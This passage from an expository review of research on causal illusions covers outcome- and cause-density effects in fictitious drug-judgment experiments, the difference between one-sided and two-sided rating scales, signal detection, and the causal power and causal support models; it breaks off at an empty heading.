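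How people react to frequent recoveries seems to depend on how many they expected. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020), in *Are the symptoms really remitting?*, describe earlier experiments in which the outcome-density effect was weaker when people saw fewer recoveries than they expected, and stronger when they saw more. This fits Jenkins and Ward's conjecture that people measure success against an assumed base rate. For example, a patient who believes that colds last three weeks will be impressed by a remedy that seems to end one in a week.

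Young children make the same error. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2017), in *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent*, had 19 children aged six and seven help find out whether a powder and a liquid made plants grow. Plants came up on 20 of 24 days for one product and on 4 of 24 for the other, but neither product made any difference. The children's median rating, out of seven stars, was seven for the first product and four for the second. When asked which worked better, 95% chose the first. In an earlier experiment, 28 slightly older children had rated two farmers, with the same medians. The second experiment asked about products instead because the older children might simply have rewarded the farmer with more plants. The children were generous in general, since the product that accompanied plants on only one day in six still earned four stars.

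Outside the laboratory, the outcome-density effect should make remedies seem effective for complaints that usually clear up without treatment. Matute and colleagues note that alternative practitioners provide 40% of primary care for back pain in the United States, and that people seldom turn to alternative medicine for disorders that rarely improve on their own. People with back pain may choose it for other reasons, such as disappointment with conventional medicine.

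### Trying to cure everyone

People with a cold cannot control how often colds get better without treatment, but they do decide how often to take the pill. Participants in the active version of the task also choose how often to use the drug, and their choice depends a good deal on their goal.

In *Illusion of Control*, Matute (1996) gave people a task in which the outcome occurred regardless of what they did. One group was told to obtain the outcome, and the other was told to behave scientifically and find out how much control was possible. People in the first group responded at almost every opportunity and developed a strong illusion of control. Those in the second responded about half the time and judged their control accurately.

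The difference helps explain why older experiments disagreed about how good people are at detecting a null contingency. Matute and colleagues point out that when participants judged accurately, the experimenters had typically told them to test the relation and explained that the best way to do so was to act on about half of the trials. But besides changing how often people act, such instructions may lead them to watch the trials without an action more closely or to understand the final question differently.

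Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, changed how often people treated patients without telling them how to investigate the drug. They asked 74 psychology students to imagine they were emergency doctors and to heal as many patients as possible. Of the 50 patients, 35 recovered, in a random order unrelated to the student's decisions. For 39 students, the drug gave every patient who took it a severe and permanent rash. The other 35 students heard of no side effect.

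Students whose drug had no side effect gave it to more than half of the patients on average, and the others gave it to fewer than half. The difference in use was about 34 percentage points. Students also rated the harmless drug about 22 points more effective, although both drugs were equally useless. To see whether use could account for the difference in ratings, the researchers estimated how the two were related among students with the same version of the drug. For every 10 percentage points of additional use, ratings were 7.7 points higher. The expected difference from use alone is therefore

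34 × 0.77 ≈ 26 points

This is slightly more than the total difference of 22. The remaining −4 points were not reliably different from zero, so there was no sign that the rash lowered ratings except by discouraging use.

The calculation assumes that use affects belief, but students who came to believe in the drug would also give it more often, which would produce much the same relation between the two. The rash may only have started a difference in use, after which use and belief reinforced each other. Blanco and colleagues think a similar vicious circle sustains faith in remedies such as homeopathy. People take them freely because they seem harmless, so they see many recoveries after taking them, and then take them more.

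### Watching somebody else prescribe

Ion Yarritu, Matute and Miguel Vadillo used a *yoked design* to separate the effect of frequent treatment from the motives of the person giving it. Active participants decided which of 100 fictitious patients should receive a drug that did nothing. Each yoked participant watched the sequence of treatments and recoveries that one active participant had generated.

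The observers saw the same coincidences between treatment and recovery but had no successes of their own. They should therefore have shown an equally strong illusion if it came from those coincidences, and none if it served to protect self-esteem. Matute and colleagues report that the two groups showed a similar illusion, and that people gave higher ratings when more patients had taken the drug. Jenkins and Ward's spectators had also made much the same errors as the people they watched.

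An older experiment found a stronger illusion when the possible cause was the participant's own action than when it was a neutral event, but its report did not include how often participants acted. People who are personally involved may act more often and so see more coincidences between the action and the outcome. The experiment therefore can't show whether the involvement itself or the extra coincidences strengthened the illusion.

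Yarritu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they controlled both the supply of the drug and whether a participant treated patients or watched. Half of the participants tried to heal as many patients as they could, knowing that a partner from the other half was following their decisions on a screen in the next cubicle. Some active participants had a large supply of the drug, and others had only enough to treat a few patients. The size of the supply influenced ratings more than whether a person was treating patients or watching. Because the experimenters set the supply, this result also answers the doubt about the side-effects experiment. People who see more patients take a drug come to think better of it, even if they had no higher opinion of it at the start.

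Matute and colleagues allow that involvement can matter. In the experiments with money, for example, nondepressed students judged the same contingency differently when they won and when they lost. But a person can believe in a worthless drug without having prescribed it or benefiting from it.

### Thirty patients, all of them treated

People who treat every patient cannot judge whether a drug works, because they have no untreated patients for comparison. In *Thinking fast and biased*, Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2026) let 200 people recruited online choose whether to treat each of 30 patients, 80% of whom would recover with or without treatment. Eighty-seven people treated all 30. They had no cases in cells c and d, so the untreated recovery rate in the formula for ΔP, c/(c + d), was 0/0.

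Such a person sees about 24 recoveries and 6 failures. ΔP could then be anywhere from −0.2, if every patient would have recovered without the drug, to 0.8, if none would have. A rating of zero, which counts as correct in this experiment, therefore has no more support than a rating of 50, and the right answer is that one cannot tell. When Jenkins and Ward asked people about someone who always responds in the same way and always gets the same outcome, fewer than a third chose "uncertain".

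The median participant treated 28 of the 30 patients, which is hardly more informative. About 64% of the time, both untreated patients will recover, which makes the drug look slightly harmful (ΔP of about −0.2). About a third of the time, one of them stays ill, and ΔP is about 0.3. People who calculated ΔP from so few cases would get a wrong answer, but they would underrate the drug more often than overrate it, so bad luck in a small sample can't explain why the average rating across all participants was as high as 66 out of 100. People who treated more patients gave higher ratings (correlation of 0.63).

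Treating everybody can be reasonable. A doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible and has a harmless drug that might help gains nothing by withholding it, unless what she would learn is useful later. Her mistake is to treat the results as a test of the drug when every patient received it.

Blanco and colleagues wanted to know whether people who rely on intuition are more prone to the illusion. They measured four *thinking styles* with a questionnaire:

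| Thinking style | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Actively open-minded | Weighing new evidence and other opinions against one's own beliefs |
| Close-minded | Thinking in black and white and being reluctant to change one's mind |
| Preference for intuition | Trusting one's first impressions |
| Preference for effort | Enjoying hard thinking |

In the planned analysis, none of the styles was reliably related to ratings. But when the researchers left out the 87 people who had treated every patient, the illusion was weaker among open-minded people (correlation of −0.34) and stronger among close-minded people (0.31) and intuitive people (0.32). Because they had not planned this second analysis, they repeated the study with 200 new participants and a passive task in which everyone saw 40 patients. Of these, 20 took the drug and 20 did not, and 16 recovered in each group.

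The same three styles were related to the illusion, but more weakly, with correlations of −0.18, 0.14 and 0.18. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's ratings. Preference for effort made no reliable difference in either experiment, perhaps because people can think hard about the wrong part of the evidence. The average rating was 51, lower than in the active task. This is expected when fewer patients take the drug, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

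Thinking style was unrelated to how often people gave the drug, although the researchers had expected reflective people to treat about half of the patients and intuitive people to treat nearly all. The 87 people who gave it to everyone did not differ from the rest on any of the questionnaires. Wanting to cure patients seems to be enough to keep even careful thinkers from collecting the evidence they would need to judge whether the drug works.

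People also differ in which part of the evidence they use. García-Arch and colleagues describe work by Béghin and colleagues, who sorted people by how they solved a separate reasoning task. Some relied mostly on a rough sense of how likely a conclusion was, and in the drug task their ratings depended more on the recovery rate among treated patients. Others looked for counterexamples, and their ratings depended more on the recovery rate among untreated patients. García-Arch and colleagues themselves found that people whose ratings fell over a long passive task later gave the drug to fewer patients when they could choose whom to treat, and so saw more of what happens without it.

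### Recoveries that are a matter of degree

In all these experiments a patient either recovers or stays ill, but real patients often feel somewhat better. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, therefore showed each patient's improvement on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the 100 patients took a drug called Cloveritol, which had no effect.

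In the first experiment, with 112 people, improvements were exactly 20 or 80, or within a few points of these values. Some people saw mostly large improvements and others mostly small ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated the drug at 4.7 on average and the second at 3.1. Varying the improvements made no difference. In the second experiment, 56 people saw improvements of every size from 1 to 99, many of them hard to call either a success or a failure. The scale now ran from −100 to +100, so people could report that the drug did harm. Average ratings were 33.6 when patients mostly improved a lot and 16.5 when they mostly improved little.

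So the outcome-density effect does not depend on dividing patients into recovered and ill. But it showed up clearly only in ratings of effectiveness. People also predicted how much each patient would improve before seeing the result. They predicted more improvement for patients who took the drug, which is also an illusion, but the difference was about the same whether large improvements were common or rare.

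Treatments also vary in dose. In *More means more?*, people saw various doses of a fictitious medicine that had no relation to recovery. They were more likely to assume that a higher dose brings greater recovery when most of the doses they saw were high. This resembles the cause-density effect, except that the doses are large rather than frequent.

In everyday life people may learn of a recovery first and then ask what the patient took. Shankar and colleagues tested whether the order of this information matters in two further experiments, with 96 and 97 people. Frequent recovery raised ratings from 17.5 to 42.9 when the patient's result appeared after the information about treatment, and from 20.8 to 44.7 when the result appeared first. Frequent treatment had a smaller effect in either order, raising ratings from 35.7 to 46.6 when the result appeared second and from 31.6 to 46.9 when it appeared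 first. For the frequency of recovery, the data were nearly seven times more probable if the order made no difference to the effect than if it did. For the frequency of treatment, the evidence was too weak to determine whether the order changed the effect.

Finally, people may disagree about whether a patient has recovered. If someone is still coughing, but less than yesterday, one observer might call that a cure and another might not. In their 2020 experiments, Blanco and colleagues had participants judge from a tissue sample, a square of light and dark cells, whether each patient was cured. A mostly light sample meant the patient was cured, and a mostly dark one meant the patient was still ill. But for ten of the treated and ten of the untreated patients, light and dark cells were equally common, so neither classification was correct. Among the other 20 patients, five of the ten who took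 the drug recovered, and so did five of the ten who did not.

The 94 students in the analysis called 43% of the ambiguous samples cured on average, but some called nearly all of them cured and others hardly any. Those who called more samples cured rated the drug as more effective (standardized coefficient 0.32). They were about as lenient with untreated patients as with treated ones, so their leniency did not create a contingency between drug and recovery. It made recovery seem more frequent, and ratings rose as they do when recovery really is more frequent. Another possible explanation is that people who judge tissue samples generously also rate drugs generously.

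In a second experiment, with 41 students, the drug worked in the unambiguous cases: 14 of 15 treated patients recovered, compared with 1 of 15 untreated patients. By the second half of the task, the students were calling ambiguous samples cured more often when the patient had taken the drug. This was reasonable given what they had learned, but a patient who wrongly believes in a remedy might interpret a half-cured cold in the same way and take ambiguous evidence as further support for the belief.

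A false belief in one treatment can also interfere with learning about others. Chow and colleagues describe an experiment by Yarritu, Matute and Luque in which people first judged a useless drug and then one that worked. Those who believed strongly in the first drug had difficulty learning that the second was effective.

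## How much of the illusion comes from the question asked

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the correct rating for a null contingency is 0, so every error is an overestimate, as it was in Gino's experiment when the mouse clicks never worked. The average rating can be correct only if every participant chooses 0.

Suppose ten people judge a drug that has no effect. They are unsure but unbiased, so their errors fall evenly on both sides of zero.

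| Scale | Answers of the ten people | Average |
|---|---|---|
| −100 to +100 | −40, −30, −20, −10, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0 |
| 0 to 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10 |

On the second scale, the four people who thought the drug harmful have to answer zero, so the group appears to believe slightly in the drug. Doubling every error would raise the average to 20. Anything that makes people less certain, such as a short series of cases or a confusing story, can therefore make the illusion look stronger.

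Shankar and colleagues used the one-sided scale, from 0 to 100, but recommend the two-sided scale for future work because some people will perceive a negative relation even if the average person does not. The one-sided scale remains common, and Blanco and colleagues used it in 2026 in their experiment with 30 patients. Its defenders argue that the idea of a medicine making patients worse might confuse people.

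### Mr X and the electric shocks

*The effects of unidirectional versus bidirectional rating procedures on college students' judgments* (Neunaber and Wasserman, 1986) is an early comparison of the two scales. Students judged a range of positive, negative and null contingencies between their own responses and an outcome. Those who rated their "control" from 0 to 100 were less sensitive to differences in contingency than those who used a scale from −100 (prevents) to +100 (causes). In a second experiment, students with the one-sided scale learned beforehand that their responses might either cause or prevent the outcome. They stopped underrating negative contingencies but still did not distinguish contingencies as well as students with the two-sided scale.

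Each of those students judged several problems and could compare them, which tends to make people more accurate. In a typical illusion experiment, people see only one null contingency. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) therefore tested the scales on a single problem in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*. They avoided medicine because a story about a new drug may itself suggest that the drug works. Instead, participants helped a Mr X work out whether the light on a strange machine he had found was related to the electric shocks it gave.

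Everyone saw 32 trials, and shocks were equally likely with the light on or off. One group then rated the light from "has no effect on shock" to "definitely causes shock". The other group's scale also extended to "definitely prevents shock", with "no effect" in the middle. Afterwards, both groups estimated how many shocks Mr X would get in 100 observations with the light on, and how many in 100 with it off. The difference between a person's two estimates is the ΔP they believed they had seen, and the last column of the table gives the average difference.

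| Trials (a, b, c, d) | Scale | People | Average rating | Difference between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 6, 6, 2 | One-sided | 57 | 56.8 | 23.5 |
| 18, 6, 6, 2 | Two-sided | 62 | 39.3 | 30.0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | One-sided | 121 | 43.0 | 8.2 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | Two-sided | 118 | 17.0 | 4.4 |

The illusion shrank with the two-sided scale, by about a third in the first experiment, where light and shock were both frequent, and by about 60% in the second, where they were not. It remained reliably above zero in both, and this remaining illusion is the better estimate of how far people are misled.

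Ng and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. The first is the one in the example of the ten guessers, and it seems to explain the smaller part of the gap. If the two-sided ratings in the second experiment followed a bell curve with their actual average (17) and standard deviation (37), moving every negative rating up to zero would raise the average only to about 25, well short of the one-sided average of 43. The second is that people avoid the ends of a scale, and the right answer on a one-sided scale is at one end. The third is careless answering. People who click at random will give an average rating of 50 on the one-sided scale and 0 on the two-sided scale, so if a fifth of the participants did this, they would add 10 points to the one-sided average.

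The two groups also answered slightly different questions. The one-sided group rated how far the light "causes" shock, and the two-sided group how far it "causes or prevents" it. Mentioning prevention may have made some people consider possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked, as it did for Neunaber and Wasserman's students.

### Knowing both rates and still seeing a cause

In the first experiment, people thought that Mr X would get 72 shocks in 100 with the light on and 45 with it off. The true figure was 75 in both cases. It made sense for people who believed this to report some effect, and on the two-sided scale their average rating of 39 was not far above the 30 that their own estimates implied. They had seen only eight trials with the light off, compared with 24 with it on, which may have been too few to learn the base rate.

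The second experiment ruled out that explanation by using 16 trials of each kind. People now estimated 53 shocks with the light on and 47 with it off, when the true figure was 50 for both. They had learned both rates almost correctly, yet still rated the light as a cause. Ng and colleagues conclude that the illusion comes partly from errors in turning two known rates into a judgment about causation, and not only from neglecting or misremembering the cases without the cause. Smedslund's nurses had also remembered the numbers fairly well but misused them.

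The conclusion needs some care because the estimates were accurate only on average. The differences people estimated between the two rates had a standard deviation of 27 points, so many people believed in a sizeable difference in one direction or the other. Those who believed in a larger difference also gave higher ratings (a correlation of about 0.46), so people did use what they thought they had seen. On a two-sided scale, however, errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the average rating was still about 13 points higher than the estimates implied. People gave their estimates after their ratings, so some may have adjusted the estimates to match, which would hide part of the gap between the two.

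### Does the drug work, or was the recovery due to the drug?

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the scale stays the same. Camara and Livesey (2023), in *Question Framing Modulates the Cause Density and Effect Density Biases*, had 270 psychology students study 48 patients, some of whom took a fictitious drug called Serizone that made no difference to recovery. Each student then used the same scale, from −100 to +100, to rate how effective the drug was for recovery and how far recovery was due to the drug's effectiveness.

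Ratings were highest when treatment and recovery were both frequent, and much lower when either was rare. So the one-sided scale does not cause the two density effects, although frequent recovery did not reliably raise the students' ratings when few patients took the drug.

Students gave lower ratings on the second question than on the first, but only if they had learned each patient's treatment before the result. Those who had seen the result first and then guessed the treatment gave about the same ratings on both questions. Camara and Livesey had expected that reasoning backwards, from recovery to its possible causes, would make people think harder and consider other explanations.

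A simpler possibility is that some people took the second question to be about the share of recoveries that the drug could explain. When treatment was rare and recovery common, only 9 of the 36 patients who recovered had taken the drug. Even someone who credited the drug with all nine of those recoveries could reasonably answer that recovery was mostly due to something else. Ratings on the second question also depended more on how often treatment was given and less on how often patients recovered, as one would expect if people read it this way. A lower rating on that question therefore does not necessarily reflect a more accurate view of the drug.

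### Twenty balls and five possibilities

A single rating at the end of the task cannot show what a person believed before it. In *Assessing Distributions of Causal Beliefs in the Illusory Causation Task*, Lee, Chow and colleagues (2023) asked some participants what they believed before seeing any cases. These participants distributed 20 balls over five possibilities: that a chemical strongly prevents cell growth, weakly prevents it, has no effect, weakly causes it or strongly causes it. Someone who is certain puts all the balls on one possibility, and someone with no idea spreads them evenly.

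Lee and colleagues scored each distribution by adding up its balls, each worth 2 on "strongly causes", 1 on "weakly causes", 0 on "no effect", and −1 or −2 on the two kinds of prevention. For example, a person with 8 balls on "no effect", 7 on "weakly causes" and 5 on "strongly causes" scores 17. A person who expects harm and benefit equally scores zero.

In the first experiment, 58 people stated their beliefs in advance, and 43 did not. Before seeing any cases, the first group put most of their balls on the two options in which the chemical causes growth, and very few on prevention or no effect. Everyone then saw 48 tissue samples, 12 in each cell, which showed no effect of the chemical. Afterwards, "no effect" received the most balls, and the average score of those who had stated their beliefs in advance no longer differed reliably from zero.

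These people's belief was strongest before they had seen any coincidences, so the usual account, in which coincidences gradually build up a false belief, does not describe them well. A positive rating at the end of such a task could be left over from an initial expectation that the cases did not fully correct. That expectation might also explain why people concentrate on cells a and b, since someone who already suspects a cause will naturally check first what happens when it is present.

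Initial expectations did not reliably predict final beliefs, which counts against the idea that the final illusion was left over from those expectations. But Lee and colleagues point out that many people ended with a score of exactly zero, which left little variation to predict. People also may not have held their initial beliefs very firmly, since they knew nothing about the chemical and may have assumed that scientists only test chemicals that look promising.

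In the first experiment, the people who had not stated their beliefs in advance showed an illusion at the end, which suggested that considering all five possibilities had protected the others. But when Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a drug and recovery from a disease (99 people in the analysis), both groups ended with an illusion of about the same size. The protection may depend on the scenario, or may have been a chance result.

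Even after 48 cases, most people spread their balls over several options. On the usual rating scale, a person who thinks "no effect" is most likely but a weak benefit is also possible has to express both thoughts in one number, and may well choose 15. That rating counts as a causal illusion, even though the person's best guess is correct.

### "I did it" or "I didn't do it"

A person may also be able to tell whether an event depended on them and still lean towards claiming it. Smoke alarms can likewise give false alarms for two different reasons. One may go off at burnt toast because its sensor cannot distinguish toast from a house fire, so it needs a better sensor. Another may have a good sensor but be set to go off at the slightest trace of smoke, so it needs a higher threshold. *Signal detection theory* provides a way to measure a person's ability to detect a signal separately from their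 tendency to report one, by comparing how often they report a signal when there is one with how often they report it when there is none.

Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, applied this method to 371 students in New Zealand. On each trial, students could click a yellow circle, and then they gained 10 points, lost 10 points or saw no change. The result came only after a click in half of the trials and by itself in the other half. Students then chose a purple circle for "I did it" or an orange one for "I didn't do it", and learned at once whether they were right.

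Students started at chance and were right about 80% of the time by the middle of the session. But 80% correct can conceal different kinds of error:

| | Claims when the person did cause the event | Claims when the person did not | Correct | Ability to tell | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80% | 0.66 | 0.29 |

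The last two columns are calculated from the odds that a person makes a claim. For Person 2, these are 90 to 10 (9) when the claim is true and 30 to 70 (0.43) when it is false. The ability to tell is half the logarithm of the ratio of the first odds to the second. The leaning is half the logarithm of their product, and is zero when the person makes both kinds of error equally often.

On average, the students leaned towards "I did it". They leaned furthest after gaining points, although they were not reliably better or worse at telling who had caused a gain than who had caused a loss. The type of result accounted for only about 4% of the variation in leaning, but the direction matches Alloy and Abramson's results with money. Students who clicked on more of the trials in which the result came by itself were less often right about those trials (correlations of about −0.65), presumably because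 a click just before the result looks like its cause.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues put most weight on another result: people who were better at telling which events they had caused leaned more strongly toward claiming events. If false claims came only from an inability to tell, these people should have leaned less. However, the measure may create part of this difference, because when a person makes very few errors, one or two more of either kind change it a great deal. Someone who claims 98 of the 100 events they caused and 5 of the 100 they did not has a leaning of 0.21. Someone who claims 60 and 50 has a leaning of only 0.09, even though they claim ten events too many in total, compared with three for the first person.

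This task also differs greatly from judging a worthless drug. Half of the events really did depend on the student, the timing of the click gave a clue each time, and the program corrected every mistake. Even so, about half of the students failed to reach 70% correct for every kind of event. The experiment therefore does not establish that someone who overrates a drug has noticed that it does nothing. Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe a closer case, in which people judged whether a chemical helped bacteria to survive. When survival was common, people reported a relation more often, but they were no better or worse at telling real relations from absent ones. At least in that experiment, the outcome-density effect was a change in how readily people reported a relation.

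People may lean toward one answer because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. In 1978, Peter Killeen trained pigeons to peck one key if their own pecking had just changed the lights and another key if the lights had changed by themselves. The pigeons were right about 80% of the time, and they reported "I did it" more often when doing so correctly earned them more food. A patient with a cheap and harmless remedy is in a similar position, since using one that doesn't work does little damage and giving up one that works could do much more.

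## Whether ΔP is the right standard: causal power, Bayesian learning and third factors

Researchers count a rating of 40 for a useless drug as an error because ΔP is zero. This is fair only if people are trying to judge what ΔP measures. Cheng thinks they are instead estimating causal power, the chance that the cause by itself produces the outcome.

### The same difference from two medicines

Suppose that two medicines may cause headaches as a side effect, and that researchers test each against no treatment.

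| | Headaches without it | Headaches with it | ΔP | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine A | 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Medicine B | 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

None of the patients who took medicine A would have had a headache without it, and a quarter of them got one. Half of the patients who took medicine B would have had a headache anyway, so the medicine could show its effect only in the other half, and half of those got a headache. Medicine B therefore looks twice as potent as medicine A, although ΔP is the same for both.

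Cheng's formula follows from the rules of probability. Let p be the medicine's causal power and b the base rate. A treated patient gets a headache if the medicine produces one, if something else does, or if both do. To find the chance of this, add the two probabilities and subtract the overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

rate with the medicine = p + b − pb

The rate without the medicine is b, so the difference between the rates is

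ΔP = (p + b − pb) − b = p(1 − b)

and therefore

p = ΔP / (1 − b)

For medicine B this gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If a cause prevents the outcome, we divide the size of the drop by b instead, because the cause can only help people who would otherwise have had it. A painkiller that reduces headaches from 50% to 25% prevents half of them.

The formula holds only if the other causes of headaches are equally common among treated and untreated patients. The medicine and the other causes must also act independently, so that the medicine is as likely to affect people who would have had a headache anyway as people who would not. Finally, a cause's power must not depend on how often the cause occurs. Cheng claims only that people's judgments should fall in the order the formula gives, not that anybody calculates with it.

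Causal power also partly justifies the habit of giving more weight to cases in which the cause is present. If 80% of treated and 50% of untreated patients recover, the drug's power is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Raising the treated rate by ten points increases the power to 0.8, whereas lowering the untreated rate by ten points increases it only to 0.67. Someone who wants to know the power should therefore give more weight to the treated patients. Beam (2017), in *Models of human causal learning*, shows that a version of ΔP that weights the two rates differently can serve as an estimate of causal power. But the reason for favouring the treated patients disappears when the rates are equal. If both are 75%, raising the treated rate by one point changes the power about as much as lowering the untreated rate by one point.

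### What "how strongly" means

Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003), in *From Covariation to Causation*, tested whether people's ratings follow ΔP or causal power. In their first experiment, 52 students in Los Angeles judged how strongly various rays cause viruses to mutate, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each kind of ray they saw 16 dishes one at a time, eight of them exposed to the ray. These are four of the 15 problems:

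| Mutated without the ray | Mutated with the ray | ΔP | Causal power | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 34 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 46 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 47 |
| 75% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 58 |

Students' ratings rose with causal power when ΔP stayed the same, but they also varied with ΔP. When every exposed dish mutated, causal power was always 1, yet the average rating fell from 89 to 58 as ΔP fell from 1 to 0.25.

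Buehner and colleagues attributed the ratings to an ambiguity in the question. "How strongly does the ray cause mutation?" can mean how much difference the ray makes to these dishes, some of which would have mutated anyway, in which case ΔP is the right answer. It can also mean how often the ray would cause mutation if nothing else did, and the answer to that is causal power. When the researchers sorted the students into two groups by their patterns of ratings, 33 were closer to causal power and 19 to ΔP. Among another 57 students, who judged vaccines that prevented a disease, 23 were closer to causal power and 34 to ΔP.

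Lober and Shanks had already criticized a preliminary report of this experiment, and in 2000 they published six experiments that went against Cheng. According to Griffiths and Tenenbaum's *Structure and strength in causal induction* (2005), some of the problems kept causal power constant and varied ΔP. In one set, the outcome occurred in all 28 cases with the cause and in 21, 14, 7 or 0 of 28 cases without it. Causal power is 1 in all four problems, but people's ratings changed with ΔP. In the three experiments that gave people the totals, average ratings correlated at 0.98 with ΔP and only 0.58 with causal power.

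In their second experiment, Buehner and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity. They showed 51 students the results of trials that randomly assigned patients to take an allergy medicine or not. Each screen showed one trial as 72 faces, frowning if the patient had a headache and smiling if not. Students first chose whether the medicine causes headaches, prevents them or has no effect. Those who chose "causes" then estimated how many of 100 people without a headache would get one if they took the medicine.

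| Headaches without the medicine | Headaches with it | ΔP | Causal power | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 12 of 36 | 30 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |

The median answers match causal power exactly. Individuals were less consistent. Only 24% stayed within ten points of causal power on all ten problems, though for 80% it was the closest rule to their answers more often than any other rule the researchers considered.

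This is good evidence that ordinary people can work out causal power, but weaker evidence that they have it in mind when they call a cause strong. The new question asks for causal power almost by definition, since it tells people to imagine 100 patients who have no headache yet. Someone asked how many more headaches there will be among 100 ordinary patients should instead answer with ΔP. Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) warn that the wording of a direct question might favour one model over another. So when a cause changes the rate of its outcome, an experimenter can't call a rating too high or too low without knowing how people understood the question.

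### When the difference is zero

When ΔP is zero, causal power is also zero, so people who rate a useless drug at 50 are wrong by either measure. The only exception is when the outcome always occurs, because 1 − b is then also zero and the formula gives 0/0, so causal power is undefined.

Cheng illustrates the exception with an allergy test she once took. Her doctor made many scratches on her back and put a different food on each. Hives broke out at every spot, which seemed to mean that she was allergic to everything. But she was allergic to the scratching itself. Hives would have appeared with or without the food, so the test couldn't show whether any food caused them. Preventive causes have the opposite exception. If nobody in a trial has a headache, the trial can't show whether a painkiller works.

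People without scientific training seem to understand both exceptions, according to an experiment in *Why Causation Need not Follow From Statistical Association* (Wu and Cheng, 1999). Cheng also notes that when the outcome always occurs, people who are allowed to say they are uncertain do so, and others tend to choose a rating near the middle of the scale. In the experiment with rays, students could not say that they didn't know. When all the dishes mutated, exposed or not, the average rating was 41, and individual ratings varied widely. Causal power is undefined in that case, so the 41 is not a causal illusion. But it was no higher than the 43 that students gave when three-quarters of the dishes mutated in both groups, where causal power is defined and equals zero. Most experiments on useless drugs use recovery rates of about 75% or 80%, so the exception for outcomes that always occur does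 not apply to them.

Causal power might still explain how the errors arise. Suppose someone misremembers a null contingency and thinks the outcome was five percentage points more frequent with the cause. If the true base rate is 20%, the power they infer is about 0.05/0.8, or 0.06. If it is 80%, they infer 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. The same memory error produces a belief four times as strong when the outcome is common. Buehner and colleagues think the whole outcome-density effect arises this way.

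They found some support in a third experiment, in which 31 students in Sheffield saw the patients one at a time. Twenty correctly judged that neither of two useless medicines had any effect. Most of the others thought that the medicine caused headaches when headaches were common and prevented them when they were rare. The explanation predicts this, since someone who wrongly sees a five-point drop should infer a strong preventive power when the base rate is low. In a fourth experiment, 16 students also said whether headaches had been more, less or equally frequent among the people who took the medicine. The seven who said "equally" for both useless medicines had all rated both as having no effect. The researchers concluded that there was "no actual outcome-density bias", only misperceived frequencies.

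Sixteen students are too few for such a strong conclusion, and they reported the frequencies after rating the medicine, so they may have chosen frequencies to match their ratings. The explanation also predicts that misperceptions will cancel out when the outcome occurs half the time. But Mr X's observers saw shocks on half of the trials and still rated the light at 17 on the two-sided scale, although their estimates of the two rates differed by only about 4 points. With a base rate near 50%, converting this difference to causal power would at most roughly double it, to about 9. Misperception could therefore account for about half of the rating, and the rest must have another source.

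### Whether there is a link and how strong it is

Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that ΔP and causal power measure how strong a causal link is, assuming it exists, but not how sure one can be that it exists. If an effect occurs in 0 of 4 cases without the cause and 2 of 4 with it, ΔP is 0.5. ΔP is also 0.5 if the counts are 0 of 50 and 25 of 50, but the larger sample is far better evidence of a link. One can also be certain that a weak link exists. For smoking and lung cancer, ΔP is only about 0.00083, yet nobody doubts that smoking causes lung cancer.

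They therefore compare the hypothesis that only background causes produce the outcome with the hypothesis that the candidate cause can produce it too. Their measure, *causal support*, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the observed cases if there is a link to their probability if there is none. It is positive when the cases favour a link and negative when they count against one. To calculate it, they average over every possible strength of the causes instead of using only the best estimate.

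This gives a reason for ratings to rise with the base rate even when ΔP is zero. Suppose that eight dishes are exposed to a ray and eight are not, and that none in either group mutates. The ray had eight chances to cause a mutation and took none. If its power were 0.5, this would happen only once in 256 trials, so the result is strong evidence against it. Now suppose that six of the eight mutate in each group. Only about two exposed dishes were left in which the ray could show an effect, and a ray with a power of 0.5 would miss both a quarter of the time. A person who is more confident that the ray is harmless in the first case is reasoning well. (If the ray might also prevent mutations, the argument loses much of its force, because a high base rate gives it more chances to do that.)

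Causal support had a correlation of 0.97 with the averages from the experiment with rays, against 0.89 for ΔP and 0.88 for causal power. It also explained a pattern in Lober and Shanks's experiments with totals that neither of the others can produce. Of three problems with a ΔP of 0.4, people gave the lowest ratings to the middle one, in which the outcome rose from 12 to 24 cases out of 30. A rise from 0 to 12 implies less causal power than that, but is less likely to be a coincidence.

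These are correlations with average ratings, after Griffiths and Tenenbaum had adjusted each model's predictions to fit the way people used the scale. When the models were used to predict individual judgments in Lober and Shanks's other three experiments, they all did about equally well on two, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.47, and causal support did slightly better on the third. More importantly for causal illusions, causal support explains the order of ratings for null contingencies but not how high they are. It treats equal rates in the two groups as evidence against a link, or at best as no evidence, so someone who started out undecided should end up doubting that the cause works, even when the outcome is common.

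### What a careful learner would believe after 48 patients

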